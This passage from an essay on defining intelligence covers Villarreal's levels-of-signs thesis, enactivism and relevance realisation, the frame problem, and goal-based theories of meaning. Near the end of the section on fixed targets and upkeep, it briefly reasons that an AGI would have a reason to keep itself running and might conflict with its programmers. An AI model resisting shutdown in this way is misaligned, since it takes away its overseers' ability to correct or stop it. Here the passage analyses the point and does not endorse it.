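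A sign carries information only if it contrasts with other possible signs. A fuel gauge that always reads "half full" gives the driver no information about the tank. Information theory expresses this with the same logarithm that Yudkowsky uses for optimisation power: a signal with n equally likely states carries log₂ n bits, so a gauge with eight equally likely readings carries 3 bits and the stuck gauge carries log₂ 1, or 0. Villarreal's *the impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer* (June 2024) traces the idea to "variety", a cybernetics term for the number of different states a system can be in. Because signs need this contrast, a code must include signs for situations that do not currently exist. This also makes error possible, since a gauge that can read "empty" can do so when the tank is not empty.

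In later comments Villarreal goes further, claiming that meaning consists only of differences. On this view, pain is whatever differs from all other experiences in a certain pattern. Many philosophers would reject this, since pain seems to have a quality of its own, but the structural intelligence thesis depends only on the weaker claim about contrast.

A first-order sign stands directly for something perceived or measured, as "bright" and "dim" stand for the amount of light in a room. A second-order sign stands for other signs, and it must stand for at least two, because a sign that stood for only one would just be another name for it.

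Villarreal's simplest example is a thermostat that controls an air conditioner. A strip of metal bends as the room gets warmer, so "bent" and "straight" form a first-order code for the temperature. The air conditioner's circuit is either on or off, and these two states form a first-order code for cooling. When the strip bends far enough, it touches a contact and closes the circuit. This switch is a second-order code because it pairs the signs for temperature with the signs for cooling. Villarreal means this literally, because the codes physically exist in the strip and the wires. Any device with a feedback loop must contain at least one code of this kind.

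A scale that covers machines has to start low, so a thermostat can reach the second level, though this may seem absurd. It would also have a little intelligence under the optimisation definition, because it keeps a room cool. A more troubling problem is that *the impossibility of a rational intelligence optimizer* lists the theory of relativity as another second-order sign. Villarreal often uses "second-order" for anything above the first level, and never says how many levels separate a thermostat from the theory of relativity.

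### What the extra levels do

Very small neural networks show most clearly why signs about signs would make an agent more capable. Villarreal's *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* (2025) compares first-order signs to a single-layer perceptron, a network that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The paper compares higher-order signs to a network with several layers.

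A hall light has a switch at each end of the hall and should be on when exactly one switch is up. Suppose a perceptron controls the light, with weights a and b for the two switches and a threshold t.

- With both switches down, the total is 0 and the light must stay off, so t is at least 0.
- With one switch up, the light must come on, so a and b are each greater than t.
- With both switches up, the light must stay off, so a + b is at most t.

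These conditions contradict each other, so no choice of weights will work. If a and b are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t. The problem becomes easy if we add two units between the switches and the light, one that fires when at least one switch is up and another that fires only when both are. We then set the light to come on when the first unit fires and the second does not. The light now responds to signs about the switches, which lets it do something that no arrangement of direct responses could.

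The argument for a third level is different, because two levels are enough in principle for any rule about a fixed number of switches. One can always list every combination that should turn on the light, but the list may be very long. If there are 20 switches and the light should be on whenever an odd number are up, the list has 524,288 entries. Somebody who compares the switches in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on, needs only 19 comparisons in five rounds. Extra levels can therefore let a small mind do what would otherwise require an enormous table. This is a strong point in favour of the thesis, and it helps to explain why people hesitate to call Legg and Hutter's gigantic lookup table intelligent.

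Higher-order signs also let an agent notice that its first-order signs are wrong, which it could not do with first-order signs alone. In everyday life, people treat the reading on a mercury thermometer as if it were the temperature. Scientists know that the mercury merely expands and contracts with the temperature, and that these thermometers fail in extreme heat. They can doubt a reading and keep inventing better instruments because they have a theory of temperature that connects many kinds of measurement.

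A further advantage is that signs made from other signs can stand for things the agent has never met. In *Higher Order Signs, Hallucination and Schizophrenia* (November 2024), Villarreal built a small computer simulation to illustrate this. The program first draws random whole numbers from a range such as −2 to 12 and gives each a letter as its sign. It then combines these signs two at a time, joining the letters and adding the numbers, and repeats this as often as the user wants. When the program combines signs of equal length, each round doubles the number of letters. With that range, a one-letter sign can stand for at most 12, but a fourth-round sign has sixteen letters and can stand for as much as 192. An imaginary creature that had only ever seen small numbers could form signs for large ones by combining the signs it had.

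The simulation is bound to give this result, because adding numbers produces bigger ones. The difficulty Villarreal describes next is more interesting. If the numbers from 30 to 37 did not really exist, the creature would still reach 35 by addition and could not tell that 35 was a fiction. A mind that can imagine a great deal therefore also needs signs for "real" and "imagined", and has to learn from experience when to apply them. Villarreal suggests that schizophrenia is a failure of this ability and that other animals don't suffer from it because they have so few higher-order signs. This is speculation, and the essay offers no clinical evidence for it. But a mind does need to tell the real from the imagined, and this counts against the thesis as Villarreal words it. Two agents could have equally many levels of signs while only one of them could tell facts from its own inventions, and most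 people would call that one more intelligent.

### Signs for operations

In October 2024 Villarreal added an idea that improves the thesis considerably. When a restaurant menu numbers its dishes, the numbers and the dishes are two separate lists, and something has to connect them, such as the rule "find the dish at that position". Villarreal calls this rule an operator and holds that every sign depends on one. The operator does roughly the job that Peirce gave to the interpretant, except that a mechanism can carry it out without anyone understanding it.

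Animals that communicate must have operators too, since something in a bird connects the alarm call with the hawk. Villarreal argues that humans also make signs that stand for the operators themselves. The plus sign stands for an operation, as do the rules of grammar and the commands of a programming language. According to Villarreal, no other primate can make such signs, and it is an open question whether any other animal can. A gorilla may perform sophisticated computations to find food or a mate, but it has no sign for what it is doing, so it can't apply the same method to an unrelated problem.

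Arithmetic shows how much this can achieve. Someone who has a sign for addition can use it on sheep, days or debts, and can also ask what happens when addition is repeated. Adding four threes gives 3 × 4 = 12, where the new sign "×" stands for repeated addition. Multiplying four threes gives 3⁴ = 81, where the raised 4 stands for repeated multiplication. Each new sign builds on the one before and shortens calculations that would otherwise be very tedious to write.

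Probably the best argument for defining intelligence by symbols is that it offers an explanation of how a system can work across many domains. Yudkowsky requires an intelligent system to do this, but the requirement does not explain how any system manages it. In Villarreal's account, a system that has named a method can take it out of the situation where it arose and try it somewhere else. If that is right, someone who wants to know whether a machine is close to AGI should ask whether it can describe its own methods and reuse them on new material, as well as how many tasks it performs.

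The evidence for the claim about animals is thinner. Villarreal says that no other primate can make signs for operators, but cites no experiments. Cassirer was more careful, and quoted the primatologist Robert Yerkes, who suspected that researchers would soon find the forerunners of human symbolic thought in apes. Humans don't always use their signs for operations either. Villarreal points out that people mostly speak in familiar phrases, including ungrammatical ones, and turn to grammar rules only when they have to say or interpret something unusual. A tester would therefore have to observe a speaker or an ape in an unfamiliar situation to find out whether it knows the rule or only a stock of examples.

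### Symbols whose meaning comes from a designer

Early AI researchers also believed that intelligence depends on symbols, but by symbols they meant physical patterns that a machine stores, combines, copies and changes by following rules, as any digital computer does. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They had earlier helped to write one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems by manipulating such patterns.

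Programs of this type took their meanings from the people who wrote them. If a programmer replaced the word "cup" with "G42" throughout a program about kitchens, the program would work as before. "Cup" is a better label only because the programmer knows what it means. For Newell and Simon, such a program could still be intelligent, since manipulating symbols is enough. Under the structural intelligence thesis, its dependence on the programmer is a serious shortcoming, because an agent has to create its own signs. A kitchen program might contain many levels of definitions and still score nothing for creating them.

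Mihai Nadin (2017), in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" Putting machine theology to rest*, objects that nobody proved the hypothesis and that its supporters never defined "symbol". The standard mathematical definition of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, has seven precise parts, but a symbol in it is merely any mark from a finite list. Nadin thinks AI researchers could have found the missing definition in Peirce's work, and blames them for ignoring it.

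This is slightly unfair to Newell and Simon, who did say when an expression in the machine designates an object. The machine must be able to use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. The thermostat's metal strip passes this test for temperature. Their hypothesis is therefore closer to Villarreal's view than it first appears. The main difference is whether the agent or its designer connects the expression to the object.

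Nadin holds that data must be tied to meaning before it informs anyone. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number. Nadin accepts that this model describes the physics of a nerve cell quite well, but says it leaves out the meaning. Likewise, a chess computer searches through positions to reach a target someone specified, whereas a human player searches among moves that mean something. Nadin argues that for living things, meaning comes from the need to stay alive.

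A number alone doesn't indicate what it measures, so a doctor can't use the figure 38.5 without knowing whether it is a temperature or a shoe size. But it doesn't follow that a machine can't connect a number with what it measures. We would find no meaning in a description of every nerve cell in a person's brain either, yet the person understands things. Nadin answers that living cells are different because no two are identical and they constantly renew themselves. The argument then rests on a claim about life, and it doesn't show why connecting a number with a fever requires renewal.

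Nadin also holds that intelligence exists only in living things. This makes artificial intelligence impossible by definition, so we can't infer from it what machines will be able to do. Villarreal defines intelligence as giving meaning without restricting it to living things. People who agree that intelligence is the giving of meaning can therefore disagree about whether a machine could be intelligent.

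### Whether every computer would qualify

One reader of the semiotic essay objected that the structural intelligence thesis measures hardware. A system is Turing-complete if it could carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and some very simple systems are. Once a machine is Turing-complete, the reader argued, the number of levels it can handle depends only on how much memory it has. A measure of intelligence should also reflect the software.

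Villarreal replied that "recursion" had perhaps been the wrong word. The thesis concerns how many signs an agent can meaningfully connect with other signs, not loops in a program, and that number depends on software. Villarreal added that some hardware, such as the single-layer perceptron, can't represent higher-order signs.

The reply correctly separates what a machine could do from what it does. A new laptop could in principle run a program that understands physics, but nobody would say that it understands physics before somebody has written and installed that program. Under the thesis, only the signs that an agent can make with its current software should therefore count.

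But the semiotic essay blurs this distinction by arguing that enough second-order signs can form logic gates, that logic gates can form a general computer, and that the capacity for many simple signs is therefore equivalent to the capacity for more complex ones. If so, adding levels above the second doesn't change what an agent can do, and the thesis measures memory after all. Villarreal could answer that extra levels save effort, as they did with the 20 switches. That would be a good answer, but the value of the levels would then depend on efficiency, which is already part of Yudkowsky's definition.

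Villarreal's simulation creates a worse problem. It consists of three short functions and produces signs of any level the user requests. The sixteen-letter signs would soon become unmanageably long, but a programmer can avoid this by storing each new sign as a reference to two earlier ones. A million levels then take about a million short records, which would easily fit on a phone. According to the thesis, this program would be more intelligent than any human.

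Villarreal presumably wants the word "meaningfully" to exclude such a program. However, Villarreal says of the simulation that a string of letters needed only to be paired with the number 370 to mean something. By that standard, all of the program's signs are meaningful. Villarreal needs a stricter standard, and the obvious one is that a new sign should help the agent to predict or do something. A supporter of the optimisation definition would happily accept that standard.

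### One word at two levels

Another reader pointed out that signs don't have a fixed order. Mathematicians in some fields treat a real number as a basic object, while those in other fields define it in terms of rational numbers (fractions). There are also two ways to explain equality. We can say that A is the same object as B, or that A and B have exactly the same properties. The reader counted the version about objects as a second-order sign and the version about properties as a third-order sign, although they mean the same thing. Being able to express something with higher-order signs therefore doesn't show that we need them.

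Villarreal answered that a sign is a word together with what it stands for. If "equality" stands for two different things, two signs share the word, and a person may know one without the other. For instance, someone can know 4 as the name of a number or as the result of a calculation.

This answer is convincing, though limited. A young child can tell whether a teddy bear is the same one as yesterday without ever having thought about all the properties of bears. A student who learns the definition in terms of properties has learned something new, even if a logician can prove that the two definitions agree. So the objection does not refute the idea that there are higher-order signs.

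It does show that the order of a sign depends on how a particular agent understands the word at a particular time, so one can't find it by looking at the word or the object. When people become used to a complicated concept, they start to treat it as a single thing, which saves memory but can lower the order. Villarreal calls this sign function collapse. A first-year student who constructs a real number out of fractions may be using more levels than a professor who has done so for thirty years. If we counted the levels in use, the student would come out as more intelligent. We would have to count the levels that a person could unpack if asked, and the professor would probably do better on that test.

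### What it would take to count the levels

Villarreal admits that one can count the signs in the simulation exactly only because it is artificial. A real measurement would first require a way to identify the signs inside an agent. This is easy with a thermostat, but researchers have no agreed method of dividing a brain or a large neural network into signs. *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* makes a start with one function that connects internal variables to data from the world and another that describes how each variable depends on the others. One reader, who took the variables to be the weights of a trained network, objected that weights are fixed numbers, so there are no relations among them to describe unless one compares many networks.

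The next requirement is a test for whether one sign depends on another, and one of Villarreal's examples suggests a promising one. When people first hear the phrase "apple juice", they understand it by combining "apple" with "juice". Later it may become just the name of a drink, and they would go on using it correctly even if "apple" came to mean pine cones. A tester could teach an agent some new words, define further words in terms of them, and then change the meaning of one of the original words. If the agent adjusts its use of a word at the fifth level without further instruction, that word depended on the others. If it carries on as before, it had learned the word only as a name. Testers could use this method on both people and machines without looking inside them.

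The tester would also have to choose the first level. For a human it might be colours, sounds and feelings, and for a language program, written characters. A machine could gain or lose several levels depending on this choice, much as the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score in Legg and Hutter's formula. Finally, the tester would need a rule for combining many signs into one result. Taken literally, the thesis ranks an agent with a single tower of ten levels above one with thousands of useful concepts at level five. This seems wrong, and a better measure would have to account for how many signs the agent has at each level and what it can do with them.

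The first guess about exactness, one of Carnap's four tests, therefore seems correct. Yudkowsky's measure cannot be computed for most real problems, but he states what one would have to count, which Villarreal has not yet done.

The thesis may also not be a definition at all. Villarreal says that logic alone can't prove it and appeals to what we know about intelligence in animals and machines. But we can only find evidence that intelligence depends on levels of signs if we already have another way to tell which animals and machines are intelligent. In practice, this means looking at what they can learn and accomplish. The thesis would then be a theory of what causes intelligent behaviour, and as a theory it could well be true. If so, an AGI would need to build many levels of signs to cope with so many different tasks, and a supporter of the optimisation definition could accept this without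 changing the definition.

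## Meaning as what matters to an agent

Under the structural intelligence thesis, a thermostat has signs for temperature and a code that pairs them with cooling. But the temperature doesn't matter to the thermostat. If the room overheats, only the people in it suffer. Some writers who connect intelligence with meaning think the main difference between a device and a mind is that things matter to a mind. They define intelligence as giving information foundational meaning rather than semantic meaning.

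### Sugar as food

The idea is central to enactivism, an approach to the mind that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo did much to develop. Their standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. A chemist who knows everything about the sugar molecule doesn't know that it is food, because being food is a relation between the molecule and an organism that can live on it. By keeping itself alive, the bacterium divides its surroundings into things that are good, bad or indifferent for it, which enactivists call sense-making.

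In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) give a similar example about water. To a single-celled paramecium, water is like thick syrup that it has to drill through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness but needs a streamlined body. What matters about the water depends on both the water and the organism.

An organism has a standard of good and bad because it must constantly manufacture itself to stay alive. A cell's enzymes help make the parts that make more enzymes, and if this stops, the cell dies. A candle flame also keeps going by using up fuel, but it doesn't build the parts that sustain it. Jaeger and colleagues say the minimal standard for any organism is that "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive".

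None of this requires the bacterium to know or intend anything. It swims up a sugar gradient by changing how often it turns, a behavior inherited from countless generations of trial and error. The behavior can fail, since there may be no food at the top, or a poison may increase in the same direction as the sugar. Jaeger and colleagues say that a bacterium can fail in this way but can't be mistaken, because it has no picture of the world that could be wrong. They reserve the word "cognitive" for agents that can be wrong about the world. Sense-making therefore begins in organisms far simpler than those in which Cassirer found symbols.

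### The frame problem

A bacterium can do so few things that it hardly has to choose what to pay attention to. An agent that knows more has to work out which parts of its knowledge are relevant to its current situation. AI researchers found out how hard this is when they tried to describe actions in logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the original difficulty, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a program has one rule about how painting changes an object's colour and another about how moving changes its position. Somebody paints a red chair blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can conclude that the chair is in the garden but not that it is blue, because its rules leave open whether moving a chair changes its colour. We can add a rule that moving doesn't change colour, but a program with 100 actions and 1,000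 properties would need almost 100,000 such rules. Logicians have since found ways to state in general that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, and this technical problem is more or less solved.

Philosophers use the same name for a wider problem. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in each context. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrated it with three imaginary robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had this fact in its memory but had not worked out that the bomb would come out with the battery. Its designers then build a robot that deduces the consequences of its actions, and the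 bomb goes off while it is proving that the wagon's wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The last robot labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and it is still listing the thousands it has to ignore when the bomb explodes.

One shortcut is to update only the facts that an action is meant to change. After taking a cup from a cupboard, a robot would record only the cup's new place. This is quick, but it misses that the spoon in the cup has moved too. Which facts are relevant also depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is clear. Programmers could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise the context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it could do this only by picking out the relevant features of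 some broader context, which it would also have to recognise, and so on without end.

Faster searching does not solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to think of searching for that pair. The same problem arises for the optimisation definition, because a system can steer efficiently only if its model of the world leaves out nearly everything.

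### The argument that framing can't be computed

In 2012 John Vervaeke, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards proposed that people manage this through a process they called relevance realisation. They argued that relevant things have no property in common, just as no single trait makes an animal fit in every environment, so there can be no general theory of what is relevant. A general process can still keep adjusting an agent to its situation, as natural selection does with a species. In their account, the mind does this by having opposing strategies compete, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones, and putting more effort into whichever is working. For example, someone who has lost their keys might search one coat thoroughly, then give up and glance around the whole flat.

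Vervaeke also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which describes the earlier account as incomplete because it takes for granted that the agent has goals and still treats relevance realisation as an algorithm. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could fully carry out relevance realisation.

Jaeger and colleagues start from the difference between a small world and a large one. A chess program operates in a small world, where someone has already specified the pieces, the legal moves and what counts as winning. An organism lives in a large world, where no one has listed what might matter. Before the organism can solve a problem by following rules, it has to frame the problem, which means turning an ill-defined situation into a well-defined task. An algorithm that did the framing would have to search through possible ways to frame the situation, and something would first have to specify which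 possibilities to search. Specifying them is another framing problem, which leads to another, and so on. Since organisms do frame problems, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they don't do it by computation alone. They call the hope of building purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream", and if they are right, AGI can't be a computer program.

### The computationalist reply

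Computationalists, who think that cognition is a kind of computation, can answer that the regress would also stop organisms unless something gave them a starting point, as evolution did for the bacterium. A machine can likewise start with a rough frame from its designers or its training, and revise that frame when it works badly. Jaeger and colleagues object that such a frame comes from outside the machine, even when it learns without labelled examples. But the bacterium did not choose its frame either. The objection may show that the machine's purposes aren't its own, but it doesn't settle whether a computation can find what is relevant to them.

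Computationalists also point out that people often get relevance wrong. A chess beginner can see the whole board and still miss what follows from the position. If an agent only has to do well enough in the time it has, it can use rules of thumb. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how the agent decides what its rules of thumb may ignore. That is a fair objection, and Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested a mechanism in 2005. They proposed that many specialised processes work in parallel and a shared "global workspace" combines the relevant contributions, so no central part has to search everything the system knows.

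The claim that framing is uncomputable also needs more support than the regress provides. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, point out that mathematicians have proved some questions about models of physical systems undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. Nobody has proved this of nature itself, because all the proofs rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision. They make this point although they are sympathetic to the idea that some cognition isn't algorithmic.

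They also distinguish between being a computer and being something that a computer can model. A Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates a steam engine, doesn't perform calculations, yet engineers can calculate what it will do. Similarly, a program might reproduce an organism's behaviour even if the organism is not a computer. Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can approximate relevance realisation, though never completely. The size of that shortfall matters most for AGI, and they do not estimate it.

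Dreyfus and others used to add that AI had succeeded only in narrow domains, where programmers knew in advance which facts could be relevant. This was true of chess programs, but today's language models deal with requests about almost any subject.

None of this explains how people or machines find what is relevant. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that no framework in cognitive science has solved this problem, including active inference, the theory that brains perceive and act to reduce the errors in their predictions. This fits Dennett's view that the frame problem is everyone's problem, and that AI researchers deserve credit for discovering it. An engineer might well build a machine that handles relevance before anyone can explain how it does so.

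The claim that relevance depends on goals is much more secure than the claim about computation. Nothing can be relevant to you if nothing is good or bad for you. One can accept this and still think a computer could have goals.

### From a pedestrian to a plan

Thórisson and Talevi do think so. They treat the generation of meaning as a computation and have a rudimentary version of it in a running system. In slightly simplified form, their formula is:

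meaning of a piece of information, now = predictions → new or updated goals → new plans

The agent bases the predictions on the new information, its model of the situation and what it already knows. The chain counts as meaning only if the agent can trace it back to its top-level goals, from which all its other goals derive.

In their example, someone points out a pedestrian to an agent that is driving a car. With some invented numbers, the steps might go like this:

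- **Prediction.** The pedestrian is 4.5 metres from the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second, so will reach it in 3 seconds. The car is 30 metres from the same spot and travels at 10 metres a second, so it will also arrive in 3 seconds.
- **Goals.** One of the agent's top-level goals is to avoid harming people. A collision would violate it, so the agent forms the new goal of stopping before that spot.
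- **Plans.** If the brakes take 5 metres a second off the car's speed every second, the car will stop in 2 seconds and 10 metres. The agent can therefore reach its new goal, and it plans to brake.

The pedestrian's meaning to the agent is this whole chain. If the pedestrian had been walking away from the road, the agent would have predicted no collision and kept its plans, and the sighting would have meant very little. The meaning also changes with time, because an hour later nothing the agent does can affect that crossing. The agent's grasp of the meaning is limited by the weakest part of the chain, so an agent with a poor idea of how pedestrians move has only a weak grasp of what this one means for it.

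A designer may supply an agent's top-level goals, such as a vacuum cleaner's goal of keeping the floors clean. Thórisson and Talevi call an agent autonomous if it can act on its own knowledge without asking anyone for help, so it doesn't have to choose its own purpose. Jaeger and colleagues hold that a machine with an assigned purpose isn't a true agent.

The formula seems to fit driving better than some other cases. One of Thórisson and Talevi's examples of foundational meaning is a guitar that your father gave you, which may lead you to plan to keep it safe. But somebody who hears that an old friend died years ago may have nothing to plan, and the news can still mean a great deal. The theory includes goals that the agent isn't actively pursuing and things it can't do, so one could say that the news ends a hope of meeting again, though that is a rather thin description of grief.

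### Tasks as symbols

Bennett (2023), in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, starts from Peirce's theory of signs and also connects meaning to goals. The paper defines a task as the situations in which it arises, the decisions that would complete it, and the rules, called models, that pick out those decisions. Bennett matches these with the parts of a symbol. In the task of staying dry, for example, a dark cloud is the sign, taking an umbrella is its effect on the person who sees it, and the rule "take cover when rain is likely" is the interpretant, which links the two.

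Many rules can fit the same experience. If it has rained on three grey Mondays, "take cover on grey Mondays" fits as well as "take cover when rain is likely". Bennett recommends the weakest hypothesis that fits, the least specific one, compatible with the largest number of decisions. Weakness differs from the simplicity in Legg and Hutter's formula, which depends on the length of a description. In February 2023, Bennett asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about a little-known person whose jobs and hobbies appeared on different websites. Its answer described several people of that name living in the area, one for each job or hobby. The weaker hypothesis that one person had all these jobs and hobbies would have fitted every website.

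When a situation fits several of an organism's symbols, the organism uses the one it prefers. Its preferences come from feelings, which natural selection produced. According to Bennett, a symbol means something to an organism only if the organism can attach feelings to it. This is because, as the philosopher David Hume observed, we cannot work out how things ought to be from a description of how they are, and feelings supply the missing "ought". Reward signals might play the same part in a machine, although Bennett thinks it would be difficult to find ones that lead to humanlike behaviour.

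Bennett infers that two agents need similar feelings and experiences to understand each other, because each works out what the other intends by considering what it would want in the other's place. On this view, an AGI with very different feelings might mean what it says and still be incomprehensible to us. The requirement seems too strong. Biologists have learned what a honeybee tells other bees when it dances, without sharing its feelings, although they did have to know that bees need nectar.

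### Whether meaning can do without goals

Without goals and needs, these theories would have no meaning left to describe. Sugar would not be food, the driver would have no reason to brake for the pedestrian, and an organism would have no basis for choosing one of Bennett's symbols over another. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, defines the meaning of information as the use that agents make of it, and calls an agent intelligent if it transforms information to increase its "satisfaction", the degree to which it has fulfilled its goals. This version of the meaning definition therefore contains the pursuit of goals and can't replace it. It adds the question of how an agent works out which information bears on its goals, though a supporter of the optimisation definition would probably count working that out as part of steering well.

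Under Thórisson and Talevi's theory, the meaning definition doesn't exclude Bostrom's paperclip maker. When the machine learns that a steel mill has closed, it predicts a shortage, forms the goal of finding another supplier and plans how to do it, so that it can keep making paperclips. The news therefore has as much meaning for the machine as the pedestrian has for the driver. Jaeger and colleagues could still object that somebody else chose the machine's goal, but not that the goal is too simple.

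Making symbols might seem to escape this dependence. A driver who has to cross the river and an angler who is glad of the quiet both learn the same fact from "The bridge is closed." Villarreal's levels of signs concern this kind of meaning. Thórisson and Talevi hold that semantic meaning depends on foundational meaning too, because a mind has to work out what a sentence means at a particular moment from what it knows then. Their argument shows that interpretation is an activity for which an agent may need a motive, but not that the sentence's content varies with that motive.

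The possibility of error provides a better argument. If a loose wire makes a fuel gauge read "empty" when the tank is full, the gauge is physically only responding to the wire. We call the reading wrong because somebody installed the gauge to show how much fuel there is. Dennett raises a related question about ideas when he asks why the thought of pain makes a child who was spanked for taking cookies leave the jar alone rather than recite a poem. He answers that nothing in the child's head could mean pain unless it tended to have the effects that suit pain, and which effects suit pain depends on what the child needs to avoid.

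A sign therefore seems to need some purpose before it can be wrong, but that purpose may be the designer's or the reader's rather than the agent's, and it may be no more than accurate prediction. A machine could build many levels of signs without caring about anything they stand for. Villarreal's converse claim, that final goals require signs, can also be true, but of different goals from the ones that let a sign be wrong. Nobody can want justice without some concept of it, for example, although a bacterium needs sugar without having any sign for the need.

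### Fixed targets and upkeep

Writers on AI usually picture a final goal as a fixed ranking of outcomes that somebody could in principle write down. A living thing, by contrast, maintains itself without aiming at any particular state. A cell has to replace its parts and alter its chemistry as conditions change, and its enzyme levels may rise and fall as long as the whole process continues. If that process fails, the agent itself ceases to exist. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, argues that things matter to organisms, and not to machines, because organisms depend precariously on their surroundings.

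One could still describe upkeep as a fixed goal by assigning 1 to every future in which the organism is alive and 0 to all others. Jaeger and colleagues themselves call staying alive the principal goal of all living beings. They add that nobody can list in advance the new goals and actions that organisms will develop, but nobody can list in advance every opportunity to make paperclips either. The main difference seems to be that an organism's goal arises from the process that keeps it in existence, whereas the paperclip maker's goal came from its builders.

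The need to stay alive can't account for everything that matters to living things. A hunger striker with a political cause still finds things meaningful, though survival no longer comes first. Natural selection may explain why there are creatures that care about anything, but it doesn't follow that survival is what they care about. If they can care about other things, it is hard to see why only something that can die could have goals that events help or hinder.

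If upkeep is necessary for meaning, an AGI would have to be something like an artificial organism. Bruiger warns that such a machine would have its own existence to look after, which might conflict with what its programmers wanted. If assigned goals are enough, an AGI could find meaning in everything it encountered while serving whatever purpose its builders gave it. It would still have a reason to keep itself running, because it couldn't serve that purpose if someone switched it off.

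## Cases on which the two definitions disagree

### A wand that turns things to gold

In 2016, two commenters on the online forum LessWrong argued about whether optimisation power is the same thing as intelligence. One, who thought it wasn't, imagined a magic wand that turns every solid object it touches to gold, works everywhere and can't be stopped. A brick has practically no chance of turning to gold by itself, so the wand has enormous optimisation power, measured in bits, yet it plainly isn't intelligent. This critic proposed defining intelligence instead as abstract thought, the ability to recognise patterns in patterns. For example, we notice that red things resemble one another, then that red and orange are both "warm", then that warm and cool shades are all colours, and even that colour has something in common with sound. This is close to Villarreal's levels of signs.

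The other commenter defended the optimisation definition by arguing that the wand lacks generality. People can learn to play Go or design rockets, but the wand can only make gold. The critic replied that a paperclip maker is just as narrow, because it can only make paperclips. The defender thought this confused having one goal with having one ability. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips may still need to solve problems, talk to people and design other machines, because all of these can help it make more paperclips.

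The critic said this assumed the point in dispute, whether something with a single goal could do all that. The defender's evidence was AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, which a computer could run in principle. It pursues only reward, but it would learn to speak if it predicted that speaking would bring reward. The critic granted that such machines are possible in principle, but said that AIXI-tl is very inefficient and that practical AI systems would not have one rigid goal. The defender answered that better methods of prediction would not change the goal.

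The defender was right that the wand and the paperclip maker are different. Richard Sutton (2001), in the essays that open with *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, borrows a comparison from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water stays trapped if it meets an upturned jar, but a frog trapped there keeps trying until it finds a way round. Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by reward, considers this ability to vary the means to a fixed end central to having a purpose. The wand is like the bubble. It looks powerful only if we rank outcomes in a way that it can't fail to satisfy. If we rank them by how much gold there is in the world, it does badly, because it makes no more gold once someone shuts it in a drawer.

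The critic's complaint about AIXI-tl is harder to answer. AIXI-tl considers every program up to a chosen length, and there are 2^300 programs of exactly 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition, so this need not count against it. But AIXI-tl would score very low on Yudkowsky's definition, so it can't show that something intelligent in his sense could have one rigid goal. The critic's forecast about practical systems was no better supported. The critic also said that no AI was remotely close to using language, which has not been true for some years.

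### Natural selection

The defender also called natural selection intelligent, because it can find remarkably good designs for almost any purpose. The critic said this was a metaphor. The defender answered that solving problems is all that matters, whatever we call it. The critic replied that being useful doesn't make a thing intelligent.

Yudkowsky includes efficiency in his definition partly so that natural selection doesn't look as intelligent as people. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he estimates that natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments, and says that human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would produce designs far better than living things. He admits that this only ranks the two and doesn't measure how much more intelligent the engineers are. *My Naturalistic Awakening* adds that people can simulate a design before they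 build it, whereas natural selection has to try everything in reality.

Some biologists think the comparison between evolution and intelligence is more than a metaphor. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) explains that evolution can change how future evolution works. One mutation may make a limb longer, while another may change whether the forelimbs and hindlimbs vary together. If they vary separately, natural selection can turn the forelimbs into wings without also lengthening the legs. A neural network likewise gets better at solving problems as it adjusts its connections. Science 2.0's *Evolution Is Intelligent* reports that Richard Watson, of the University of Southampton, uses learning theory to explain how natural selection produces designs that look intelligent. This is a good reason to say that evolution learns, but a weaker reason to call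 it intelligent, because spam filters also learn.

The structural intelligence thesis, one version of the meaning definition, has trouble excluding natural selection. The genetic code pairs groups of three chemical letters with the building blocks of proteins, and some genes switch other genes on and off. If a thermostat's metal strip contains a code, so does a genome, and a genome has many levels of control. Natural selection created those levels, and DNA stores them. Villarreal could say that natural selection isn't an agent, but would then need a definition of "agent" that includes thermostats. Writers who emphasise foundational meaning can exclude natural selection more easily, because nothing matters to it, not even the extinction of a species.

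### Inherited wealth and the stock market

When Yudkowsky published his measure of optimisation power, Robin Hanson asked what distinguished it from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Someone who inherits ten million pounds can have a house built exactly as they like, which is a very improbable arrangement of bricks. One reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, because the heir pays architects to do the thinking.

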